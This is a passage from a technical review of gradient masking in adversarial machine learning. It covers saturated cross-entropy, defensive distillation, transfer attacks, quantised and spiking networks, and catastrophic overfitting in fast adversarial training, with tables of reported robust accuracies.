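| 1 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Gradient is accurate |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Probability of the correct class rounds to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Below the normal range; some hardware returns zero |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | Gradient is exactly zero |

Multiplying the margin by 100 does not move the boundary, where the margin is zero, so the distance to the boundary is the same in every row. At c = 100, however, FGSM and PGD cannot leave the starting point. An attack on the margin uses the gradient 100∇m, which has the same signs as ∇m, and succeeds in one step if the boundary is within the budget.

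FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they work as well with a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ as with a gradient of 1. This kind of masking begins abruptly, when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Random starting points rarely help. In the last row, the gradient stays at zero until the margin has fallen to about 103, 90% of the way to the boundary, and random noise rarely gets that far because most of its effects on the score cancel.

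### Defensive distillation

A defence from 2016, defensive distillation, multiplies the logits in just this way. Brendel and colleagues describe its three steps:

1. Train a "teacher" network whose logits are divided by a temperature T before conversion into probabilities.
2. Train a second network of the same design on the teacher's probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
3. Use the second network with T = 1.

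During training, the second network learns logits large enough to give confident answers after division by T. Removing the division makes the inputs to the final step T times larger. The last row of the table shows the case where T = 100.

The success rate of gradient attacks fell from close to 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner then restored it to almost 100% by running the same attacks on the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. The attacks had failed only because the computer had rounded the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero.

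Brendel and colleagues checked the result with their label-only Boundary Attack, which found adversarial examples for distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FGSM had failed. Its median squared change per pixel value on MNIST was 3.6 × 10⁻³ for an ordinary network and 4.2 × 10⁻³ for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations fairly similar in size. If we take square roots to compare lengths, the distilled network's boundary appears about 8% farther away on MNIST and 52% farther on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have moved the CIFAR-10 boundary somewhat, though an attack that stopped early would produce the same difference. Both increases are far too small to explain a 0.5% success rate.

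### Why transfer attacks get through

A transfer attack avoids masked gradients by using the gradients of another model. Papernot and colleagues trained such a substitute using only the target's labels, starting with a small set of inputs. They then moved the inputs in directions to which the substitute was sensitive, collected the target's labels for the new inputs, trained the substitute again, and repeated the process. With 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, they trained a substitute whose adversarial examples fooled that classifier 96.19% of the time at ε = 0.3.

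*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* explains why an attack built using a substitute model works on a masked model. The defence flattens the target's output around each training example but doesn't correct its wrong predictions. The substitute has learned roughly the same classes without the flattening, so its gradients still point towards inputs that the target misclassifies.

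Papernot and colleagues found gradient masking in a network they had adversarially trained on perturbations of size 0.15. When they attacked it with perturbations of size 0.3, examples computed from its own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples computed from a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time. The network's own gradients should provide more information about it than the substitute does, so their lower success rate shows that they were hiding adversarial examples.

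The pattern disappeared when they trained the network on perturbations of 0.3. With perturbations of 0.4, attacks using the network's own gradients succeeded 29.56% of the time, while those using the substitute's gradients succeeded only 10.30% of the time. Transfer depends on the two models making similar mistakes, and some defences are designed to reduce that similarity. Brendel and colleagues note that adversarial training with examples from several other networks gave strong protection against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

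### Ballot classifiers with no defence

Masking can also appear in networks that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. This is an easy task with two classes, and the networks become extremely confident. The paper used PGD to attack a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, starting from 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. All 1,000 images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on the same kind of image.

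The group traced the zero gradients to the last layer. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned zero. The predicted probabilities were then (1, 0), the same as the correct answer, so the difference was (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this difference by the derivatives of every earlier layer, so the gradient at the image was also zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient. The graphics hardware worsened the problem, because its default number format for these calculations keeps only 10 bits of precision after the leading digit.

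The usual remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that divides the correct class's lead over the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. A two-class model has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator. An attack using this loss follows the gradient of the decision function directly. The table gives the ResNet-20's robust accuracy under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with each loss. The harder training set adds computer-generated marks that are difficult to classify.

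| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficult marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With difficult marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

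A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so any accuracy left in the last column reflects a failed search. On the network trained with difficult marks, the cross-entropy attack missed adversarial examples that lay within 4/255 of every test image. On the network trained with clear bubbles, the better attack found none at 8/255 that the cross-entropy attack had missed. That network had masked gradients, but as far as these attacks can show, its boundary was also far from the test images. A zero gradient means that the search has failed, and the distance to the boundary remains unknown.

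### Rounding errors short of zero

A gradient can become inaccurate long before it reaches zero. The cross-entropy gradient has one term that lowers the correct class's logit and others that raise the wrong classes' logits. The first term is proportional to 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the correct class. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding affects 1 − p₁ more as p₁ approaches 1. The rounding error is less than 0.1% of its value at a logit margin of 10 but can reach 10% at 15, and above about 17 the computed value is zero. The term for the wrong class stays nonzero up to a margin of about 100, so between 17 and 100 the attack follows only half of the gradient it needs.

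Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive an upper bound on the relative error and show that this bound grows as 1 − p₁ shrinks. To reduce the error, they rescale the logits before computing cross-entropy so that the gap between the two highest logits equals a chosen value t. They recompute the best t at every step of the attack and call the resulting loss T-MIFPE. An earlier version, MIFPE, always used t = 1.

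With two classes, the best t maximises t/(1 + eᵗ) and is about 1.28. The wrong class then has a probability of about 22% whatever the original margin, and rounding is harmless. At t = 1 the expression is only 3% or 4% below its maximum, which may help to explain why the new version barely improves on the old one in the experiments.

The largest effect was on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence called neural level sets. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, but it fell to 40.07% under PGD on the logit difference, 40.12% under T-MIFPE, and 39.77% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points and PGD with cross-entropy by only 2.2, so PGD with cross-entropy missed about 95% of the accuracy loss that AutoAttack revealed.

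On the other 14 networks in the same comparison, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower under T-MIFPE than under ordinary cross-entropy. Smaller floating-point errors, to which Yu and colleagues attribute these gains, can't be the whole explanation. The logit difference avoids the exponentials that cause those errors, yet it did slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy on three of the 14 networks. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, which may matter as much as rounding. Repeating the cross-entropy attacks in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects. On a network trained with another method, MMA, accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack, so something other than rounding was obstructing the search.

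### Imbalanced gradients

Exact arithmetic and a loss based on logits do not guarantee a useful gradient. The correct class's lead is a difference between two logits, so its gradient is the difference between their gradients. These gradients are imbalanced if one is much larger than the other near the input. The larger one then determines the direction of the attack, even when following the smaller one would lead to an adversarial example.

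For example, suppose the attacker can change one input value by δ, between −1 and 1. The correct class's logit falls steeply from 2.3 to 1.7 as δ rises from −0.1 to 0.1, and is constant elsewhere. The wrong class's logit is 1 − 1.5δ. At δ = 0, the correct class leads by 1, and raising δ shrinks this lead because the correct logit falls faster than the wrong one. PGD with small steps from δ = 0 therefore raises δ and stalls near 0.1, where the correct class still leads by 0.85. Lowering δ to −1 puts the wrong class ahead by 0.2. An attack that starts by increasing only the wrong class's logit reaches δ = −1, and so does PGD from any starting point below −0.1.

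PGD fails here because of curvature in a logit. It can't have chosen the wrong target class, as it did on the linear network, because there is only one incorrect class.

### Quantised networks

Many devices store and process a network's values as small integers to save memory and energy. This quantisation involves rounding, and the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, that a heavily quantised network can look resistant to gradient attacks for this reason alone.

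Rounding can remove the gradient while barely moving the decision boundary. If a linear classifier rounds its inputs to steps of size s, no input value moves by more than s/2. The distance to the boundary, measured by the largest change to any coordinate, therefore changes by at most s/2. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, that is at most a sixteenth of the budget. Rounding inside a deep network can have larger effects, because later layers may amplify the errors.

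Recent experiments have given different results on how much masking quantisation causes. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Direct attacks reduced accuracy to 22.57% on a network rounded after training and 22.52% on one trained with simulated rounding. Attacks transferred from the 32-bit version reduced it to 22.78% and 22.70%. If the 8-bit gradients had been masked, the transferred attacks should have been clearly more effective, but they were slightly less effective. For the network trained with simulated rounding, the 8-bit and 32-bit gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. The true derivative of rounding could not produce such a close match, so the attack presumably used a smooth substitute for it, as BPDA does.

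*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports a much poorer match between quantised and 32-bit gradients. For attacks that alter one patch of an image, the cosine between them was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. The match was worse for attacks that spread small changes over all pixels. A cosine of 0.28 is still far better than chance in an image with thousands of pixel values, so even these gradients carry some information.

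*Breaking TinyML* (2026) attacked 8-bit networks running on real hardware, using surrogates trained from 50,000 queries. Adversarial examples from the surrogates worked about equally well on 8-bit and full-precision networks. Against the 8-bit networks, they reduced accuracy by over 20% more than attacks that estimate the target's gradient from its outputs. The paper gives gradient masking as the likely reason. This is plausible, because a change too small to alter any rounded value leaves the output the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. Together, the three studies suggest that the number of bits matters less than how the attacker computes the gradient.

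### Spiking networks

Each unit in a spiking neural network accumulates input in a membrane potential and emits a pulse of 1 when the potential crosses a threshold. Its output is therefore a step function, which, like rounding, has no useful derivative. To train such a network, researchers replace the derivative with a surrogate gradient, often a triangular function centred on the threshold and zero beyond a certain distance from it.

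An attacker needs a surrogate too, and there is no single correct one. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested seven surrogates, leaving the network's output unchanged, and found that the choice strongly affected attack success. The measured robust accuracy of a spiking network therefore depends on a function that the network doesn't use when it runs. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same surrogate used in training, a common practice, can give a false sense of security. Its own tests repeat the attack with different surrogates until an attack succeeds.

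This ambiguity makes some defences hard to judge. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network so that fewer membrane potentials lie in the range where the surrogate is above zero. Without adversarial training, its CIFAR-10 network kept 20.55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier method. A unit whose potential is far from the threshold is harder to flip, which is real robustness, but its surrogate gradient is also zero, which is masking. The paper reports gains under several ways of approximating the gradient, and PGD did far more damage than FGSM, which left 47.59% accuracy. Both results suggest that the gradients are still of some use to an attacker, but an attack that uses no surrogate would be a better test.

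*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports the same problem in undefended networks. One design, SEW-ResNet, withstood attacks about as well as several specialised defences, while another, Spiking-ResNet, did not. Many entries of SEW-ResNet's gradient were zero, which the paper suggests weakens gradient attacks. That would explain SEW-ResNet's accuracy under attack even if its decision boundary were no farther from the inputs.

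Training methods that update each layer separately cause a further problem, because their gradients do not describe the whole network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found obfuscated gradients in networks trained this way, and distinguishes them from the shattered, stochastic and vanishing types. Its attack uses gradients from a surrogate model but otherwise leaves FGSM or PGD unchanged.

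When a stronger attack lowers a spiking network's accuracy less than a weaker one, it does not always mean the gradients are masked. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that locates objects in images. Ten steps of PGD cut its detection accuracy by 92.0%, while 100 steps of the stronger APGD cut it by 89.4%. However, both attacks were minimising the network's total confidence in its detections rather than its accuracy, and APGD did this better, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with 29.0% for PGD. Kang and Baek conclude that the gradients were informative.

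### Which kinds of masking change the boundary?

The forms of masking differ in what they do to the boundary, and so in whether the measured robustness contains anything real.

| Source of masking | Effect on the decision boundary | What restores the search |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated cross-entropy | None | A loss based on logits |
| Rounding errors in the gradient | None | Rescaled logits or higher precision |
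| Rounded inputs, units or pulses | Adds small steps; can shift it | A smooth substitute for the step, or transfer |
| Randomness | Differs from one run to the next | Averaging gradients over runs |
| Replacing the image before classification | Can move it in either direction | Treating the replacement as the original |
| Flattening around training examples | Can leave it in place | Gradients from farther away, or transfer |

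Saturation and rounding errors corrupt the gradient but don't change the predicted labels, so a flat decision boundary stays flat. An attack that follows the boundary using only those labels behaves exactly as it would on the unmasked network. Imbalanced gradients are likewise a property of the scores on the way to the boundary and don't indicate the boundary's shape.

Rounding steps and randomness can also hinder attacks that use only labels. HopSkipJump's random changes may all return the same label if they are smaller than a rounding step. A randomised classifier can give two answers for the same input, which can make a binary search keep the wrong half of its interval. The attacker can make larger changes or repeat queries, but the attack then needs more queries in total.

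Defences that replace the image can move the decision boundary, because the classifier no longer sees the attacker's input. This may account for a little of PixelDefend's 9% accuracy under attack. Most of the 46% originally reported came from the difficulty of computing a gradient, and disappeared once Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient well enough.

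## Why does training sometimes produce masked gradients?

Training can give a network misleading gradients even without rounding, randomness or saturated probabilities. The best-studied cases come from adversarial training, which is meant to make networks robust. The problem usually arises when the attack used in training takes only one gradient step, because anything that makes that step fail also lowers the training loss.

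### Two ways to satisfy the objective

Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause. In practice, training substitutes the loss that an attack finds. With FGSM as the attack, training minimises the average over the training images of

ℓ(x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)))

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) points out that a sufficiently flexible network can make the loss on FGSM examples small in two ways. In the robust solution, no change within the budget causes a high loss, so the FGSM example has a low loss. In the degenerate solution, the loss is high somewhere within the budget, but the linear approximation at x is so poor that FGSM doesn't find that point. The training objective can't distinguish these solutions because it depends only on the loss at the single point that FGSM reaches.

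A loss that rises and then falls along the gradient is a simple degenerate solution. Let t be the share of the budget covered in the FGSM direction, and let the loss along that path be

ℓ(t) = 0.05 + 8t(1 − t)

The slope at the original image is 8, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 8.05 at the edge of the budget (t = 1). The true loss peaks at 2.05 halfway there and falls back to 0.05 at t = 1, where FGSM lands. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong prediction, so the network misclassifies every image from t = 0.09 to t = 0.91. A robust network whose loss climbed steadily from 0.05 to 0.3 would make no errors on this path, but its training loss would be six times higher. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget finds a misclassified image at its first step.

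Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the degenerate solution in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had trained on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/256. The single-step attack moved each image towards the class with the lowest score. On an ordinary Inception v3, the loss from this attack was 19% of the loss from a multi-step attack. On the adversarially trained version it was 7%, and the cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network, so the gradient had not vanished as it does when cross-entropy saturates.

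The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random half-step followed by one gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps. The gradient at the image was therefore a worse guide than a random direction. Single-step examples computed from this network were also weaker against other networks. They made Inception v4 misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had weakened the attack in general, as well as teaching the network to classify the attack's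 examples correctly.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, also attribute the apparent robustness of networks trained on single-step attacks to gradient masking. Adding a random step to the training attack doesn't always prevent it. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, it was over 90% accurate against the attack used in training but 18.0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps.

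### A collapse within one epoch

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that single-step training can still produce real robustness if FGSM starts from a random point within the budget. They checked two small MNIST networks with exact verification, which doesn't depend on an attack finding the errors. The FGSM-trained network was provably correct on 96.8% of test images for every change up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

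They also identified the failure that had given single-step training its bad reputation, and named it catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust and then, within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), loses all its robustness to PGD while becoming almost immune to FGSM. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, catastrophic overfitting reduces accuracy under PGD to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training.

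In their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, small changes to the training recipe decide the outcome. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
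| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Accuracy on unaltered images can't be used to detect the collapse, since collapsed networks have some of the highest figures. Wong and colleagues instead ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on the attacked images suddenly fell. This preserves the robustness gained so far, but accuracy on unaltered images is much lower. FGSM training with a random start took 12 minutes and PGD training took 69, which explains why researchers kept trying to prevent collapse in the faster method.

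*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a network whose accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as effective as PGD's full search.

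Unlike saturated cross-entropy, catastrophic overfitting brings the decision boundary closer to the images as well as making FGSM miss it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the usual length. Longer steps do more harm to a robust network, but after catastrophic overfitting the paper found that shorter steps did more harm. It also used the length of perturbations from a second attack to check that unaltered images had moved much nearer to the boundary. Wong and colleagues had also seen PGD's successful perturbations shift from the edge of the budget towards its interior.

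### Wrong direction or wrong distance?

Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly the full budget. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM training fails because the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but enlarging each pixel's change to the full budget. The resulting network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training, so the smaller changes were unnecessary.

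Their own explanation is that FGSM works only while the loss is close to linear. To track this, they define gradient alignment as the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. On this account, a random start helps because clipping makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With the recommended settings, the perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. Ordinary FGSM with that step size and no randomness did equally well, reaching 45.35% compared with 45.60% for the random start, when both stopped early.

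A very small network can collapse in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise. A small random change then switched many of its ReLUs from off to on and altered the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

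Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the FGSM step. They take the images that a network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and measure the share that it would misclassify after some shorter step in the same direction. They call this share "distortion". The rising and falling loss above is an example. In their main experiment, distortion first appeared in epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD began to fall. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when the network recovered, and then returned for good.

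Their remedy keeps the FGSM direction and changes only the distance. Training checks a few evenly spaced points along the step and uses the first one that the network misclassifies, or the full step if there is none. With four checkpoints, training in the example would use the image at t = 0.25, where the loss is 1.55, instead of the one at t = 1, where it is 0.05. This method prevented the collapse, but shortening every image's step by the same average amount did not, so the distance has to suit the individual image.

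In both accounts, a collapsed network has a highly curved loss, but the accounts differ on what single-step training gets wrong, and each group's experiments limit the other's claim. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD training used only full-size changes and did not collapse, so a fixed size can't be enough to cause the failure. Kim and colleagues avoided the collapse while keeping the single-step direction, so a better direction isn't essential either. In the successful versions, the training examples still have a high loss, which either a better direction or a better distance can achieve.

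de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, complicate the argument about perturbation length. Their method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise before the gradient step and never clips the result. This lengthens the average perturbation, yet it prevents the collapse at large budgets. Shorter perturbations therefore can't be the only reason that noise helps.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts help a network recover from brief collapses. The paper still obtained a robust network without random starts by switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. A random start on its own seems to delay collapse, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). Collapse also depends on the training images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive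 Step Size* (2022) found that networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first as the step size grew.

The speed of the collapse suggests positive feedback. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal adversarial examples", whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few appear before any collapse is visible. Training on them does not reduce the high loss partway along the attack step, so the distortion grows and more abnormal examples appear. The work's remedy, AAER, penalises changes in these examples and needs little extra computation.

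### Penalising non-linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

where λ sets its strength. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so a loss can become steeper or flatter without incurring it. That suits FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Unlike Qin and colleagues' regulariser, GradAlign does not search for the worst point within the budget. But the penalty itself contains gradients, so training has to differentiate through a gradient calculation. This double backpropagation made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

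Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid that cost with ELLE, a penalty that uses losses alone. It picks two random points a and b within the budget around x and a random weight α between 0 and 1, and computes

[ℓ(αa + (1−α)b) − αℓ(a) − (1−α)ℓ(b)]²

The first term is the loss at a weighted average of the two points, and the other terms are the same weighted average of their losses. If the loss is linear, these are equal and the penalty is zero. For the loss 2δ + 10δ² used earlier, take a = −0.5, b = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The losses at the two points are 1.5 and 3.5, which average 2.5, but the loss at the midpoint is 0, so the penalty is 2.5² = 6.25. ELLE therefore penalises changes in steepness that GradAlign does not. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that adjusting the penalty's strength during training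 helped considerably, especially with large budgets.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the error of a linear approximation and reports a much flatter loss and no distortion of the boundary.

Kim and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of method affects training time. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255.

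| Training method | Unaltered | FGSM | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 44.3% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| FGSM with three checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |
| TRADES, 7 steps | 85.3% | 50.7% | 38.6% | 15.1 |

In this test, GradAlign took longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace, and the resulting network was less robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack for GradAlign after 30 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule, so the result depends heavily on the training setup. The collapsed network in the first row was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. One likely reason is that FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the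 network.

### Changing the step instead of the loss

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, build on the idea that the step length causes the problem. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths and found that its accuracy fell, recovered and fell again as the length changed. For instance, accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network resists only attacks with certain step lengths, ε.

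The warning signal PertAlign is the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the finished adversarial example. Training already requires both backward passes, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one FGSM training run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Gradient alignment dropped at about the same time but takes more computation.

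SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size:

α* = α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

Here g is the gradient at the start, p contains the signs of g's entries, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and g′ is the gradient at the adversarial example. If the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ reaches 1, the loss isn't flattening along the step, and SORA takes the largest step it allows. If the loss is quadratic and α₀ is the step that led to g′, the formula gives the exact peak. In the rising and falling example, the slope is 8 at the start and −8 after a full step, so the ratio is −1 and α* is 1/2, where the loss is highest.

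In practice, Teymourian and colleagues fix α₀ at 0.02, average the ratio over earlier batches, and apply the result to the next batch. They cap the step at twice the budget, so at ε = 8/255 the step drops below this cap only when the ratio is below about 0.68. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and α*.

They compared SORA with 15 other methods on six datasets. The table covers two of the harder ones, PathMNIST (medical images of tissue) and ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet).

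| Training method | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

ELLE also stayed robust on the medical images, but it needed substantially more computation or memory. Each competing method used the best single configuration from its earlier publication, which favours a method designed to work without tuning. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings, but found none for these competing methods that worked well on PathMNIST without performing much worse elsewhere.

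Removing parts of SORA helps to separate the effects of its two ideas. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random variation between pixels, and 17.23% without the step-size formula. Getting the step size right mattered far more than variety, which agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result against the variety explanation. On CIFAR-10, SORA took its maximum step almost throughout, so the formula had little to correct. A method tested only on CIFAR-10 may never have been exposed to the conditions that cause a collapse.

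### Multi-step training can fail too

More gradient steps make the degenerate solution harder to reach, but don't rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with two-step PGD at ε = 16/255. Average accuracy under attack was 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, because only some of the runs collapsed.

TRADES uses even more steps. It minimises the ordinary loss plus β times the divergence between the network's predictions for an image and for an adversarial version of it. The second term would be small if predictions were stable across the whole budget, or if the loss surface kept the attack from finding the places where predictions change.

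Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found such masking in 2025. TRADES networks looked more robust than they were under certain combinations of batch size, β and learning rate. Li and colleagues diagnosed it with the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), which measures whether an attack has finished climbing. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it equals

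ε‖g‖₁ − δᵀg

where δ is the change the attack settled on and g is the gradient there. This is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. With one input value, a budget of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, FOSC is 0 at δ = 0.5, where the attack can go no further, and 2 at δ = −0.5. A high value after many steps means that the attack has not converged, as happens on a jagged loss. A low value proves less, since FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient has vanished, including on a network with saturated cross-entropy.

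Talluri describes adding Gaussian noise to the training images as a remedy. Not every TRADES network has the problem. Kim and colleagues found no distortion in their network at any point in training, and its accuracy was 39.3% under PGD and 38.6% under AutoAttack. Each trained TRADES network therefore needs to be checked individually.

### Is restoring linearity enough?

Restoring linearity seems to be enough to stop catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, GradAlign with a well-chosen λ prevented it at budgets up to 32/255, and at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs. A CURE-style penalty also prevented it at 16/255, but the network was less robust than with GradAlign (25.38% versus 28.88%).

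It is less clear that linearity is necessary to prevent the collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient but is not required. N-FGSM, SORA and the checkpoint method all avoid the collapse without penalizing nonlinearity. This is weaker evidence, because a network can stay nearly linear without such a penalty. For example, SORA's PertAlign remained high on CIFAR-10.

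Linearity alone does not make a network robust. An untrained ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85, although a network with random weights classifies no better than chance. At 32/255, the GradAlign network had not collapsed, but its accuracy under attack was 12.93%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The penalty also brought no benefit when there was no collapse to prevent. Adding it to two-step PGD training at 8/255 changed accuracy from 48.43% to 47.76%, a difference within the variation between runs.

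GradAlign networks were also less accurate under attack than networks trained with ten PGD steps, by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 points at 16/255. Some masking may remain at 16/255, where AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's measured accuracy by 8 points, from 28.88% to 20.56%. At 8/255 the drop was only 3 points, about the same as for FGSM training with a random start. The larger drop could also occur without masking, because a stronger attack may have more room to improve at a larger budget. An AutoAttack figure for a PGD-trained network at 16/255 would settle whether masking remains, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't give one.

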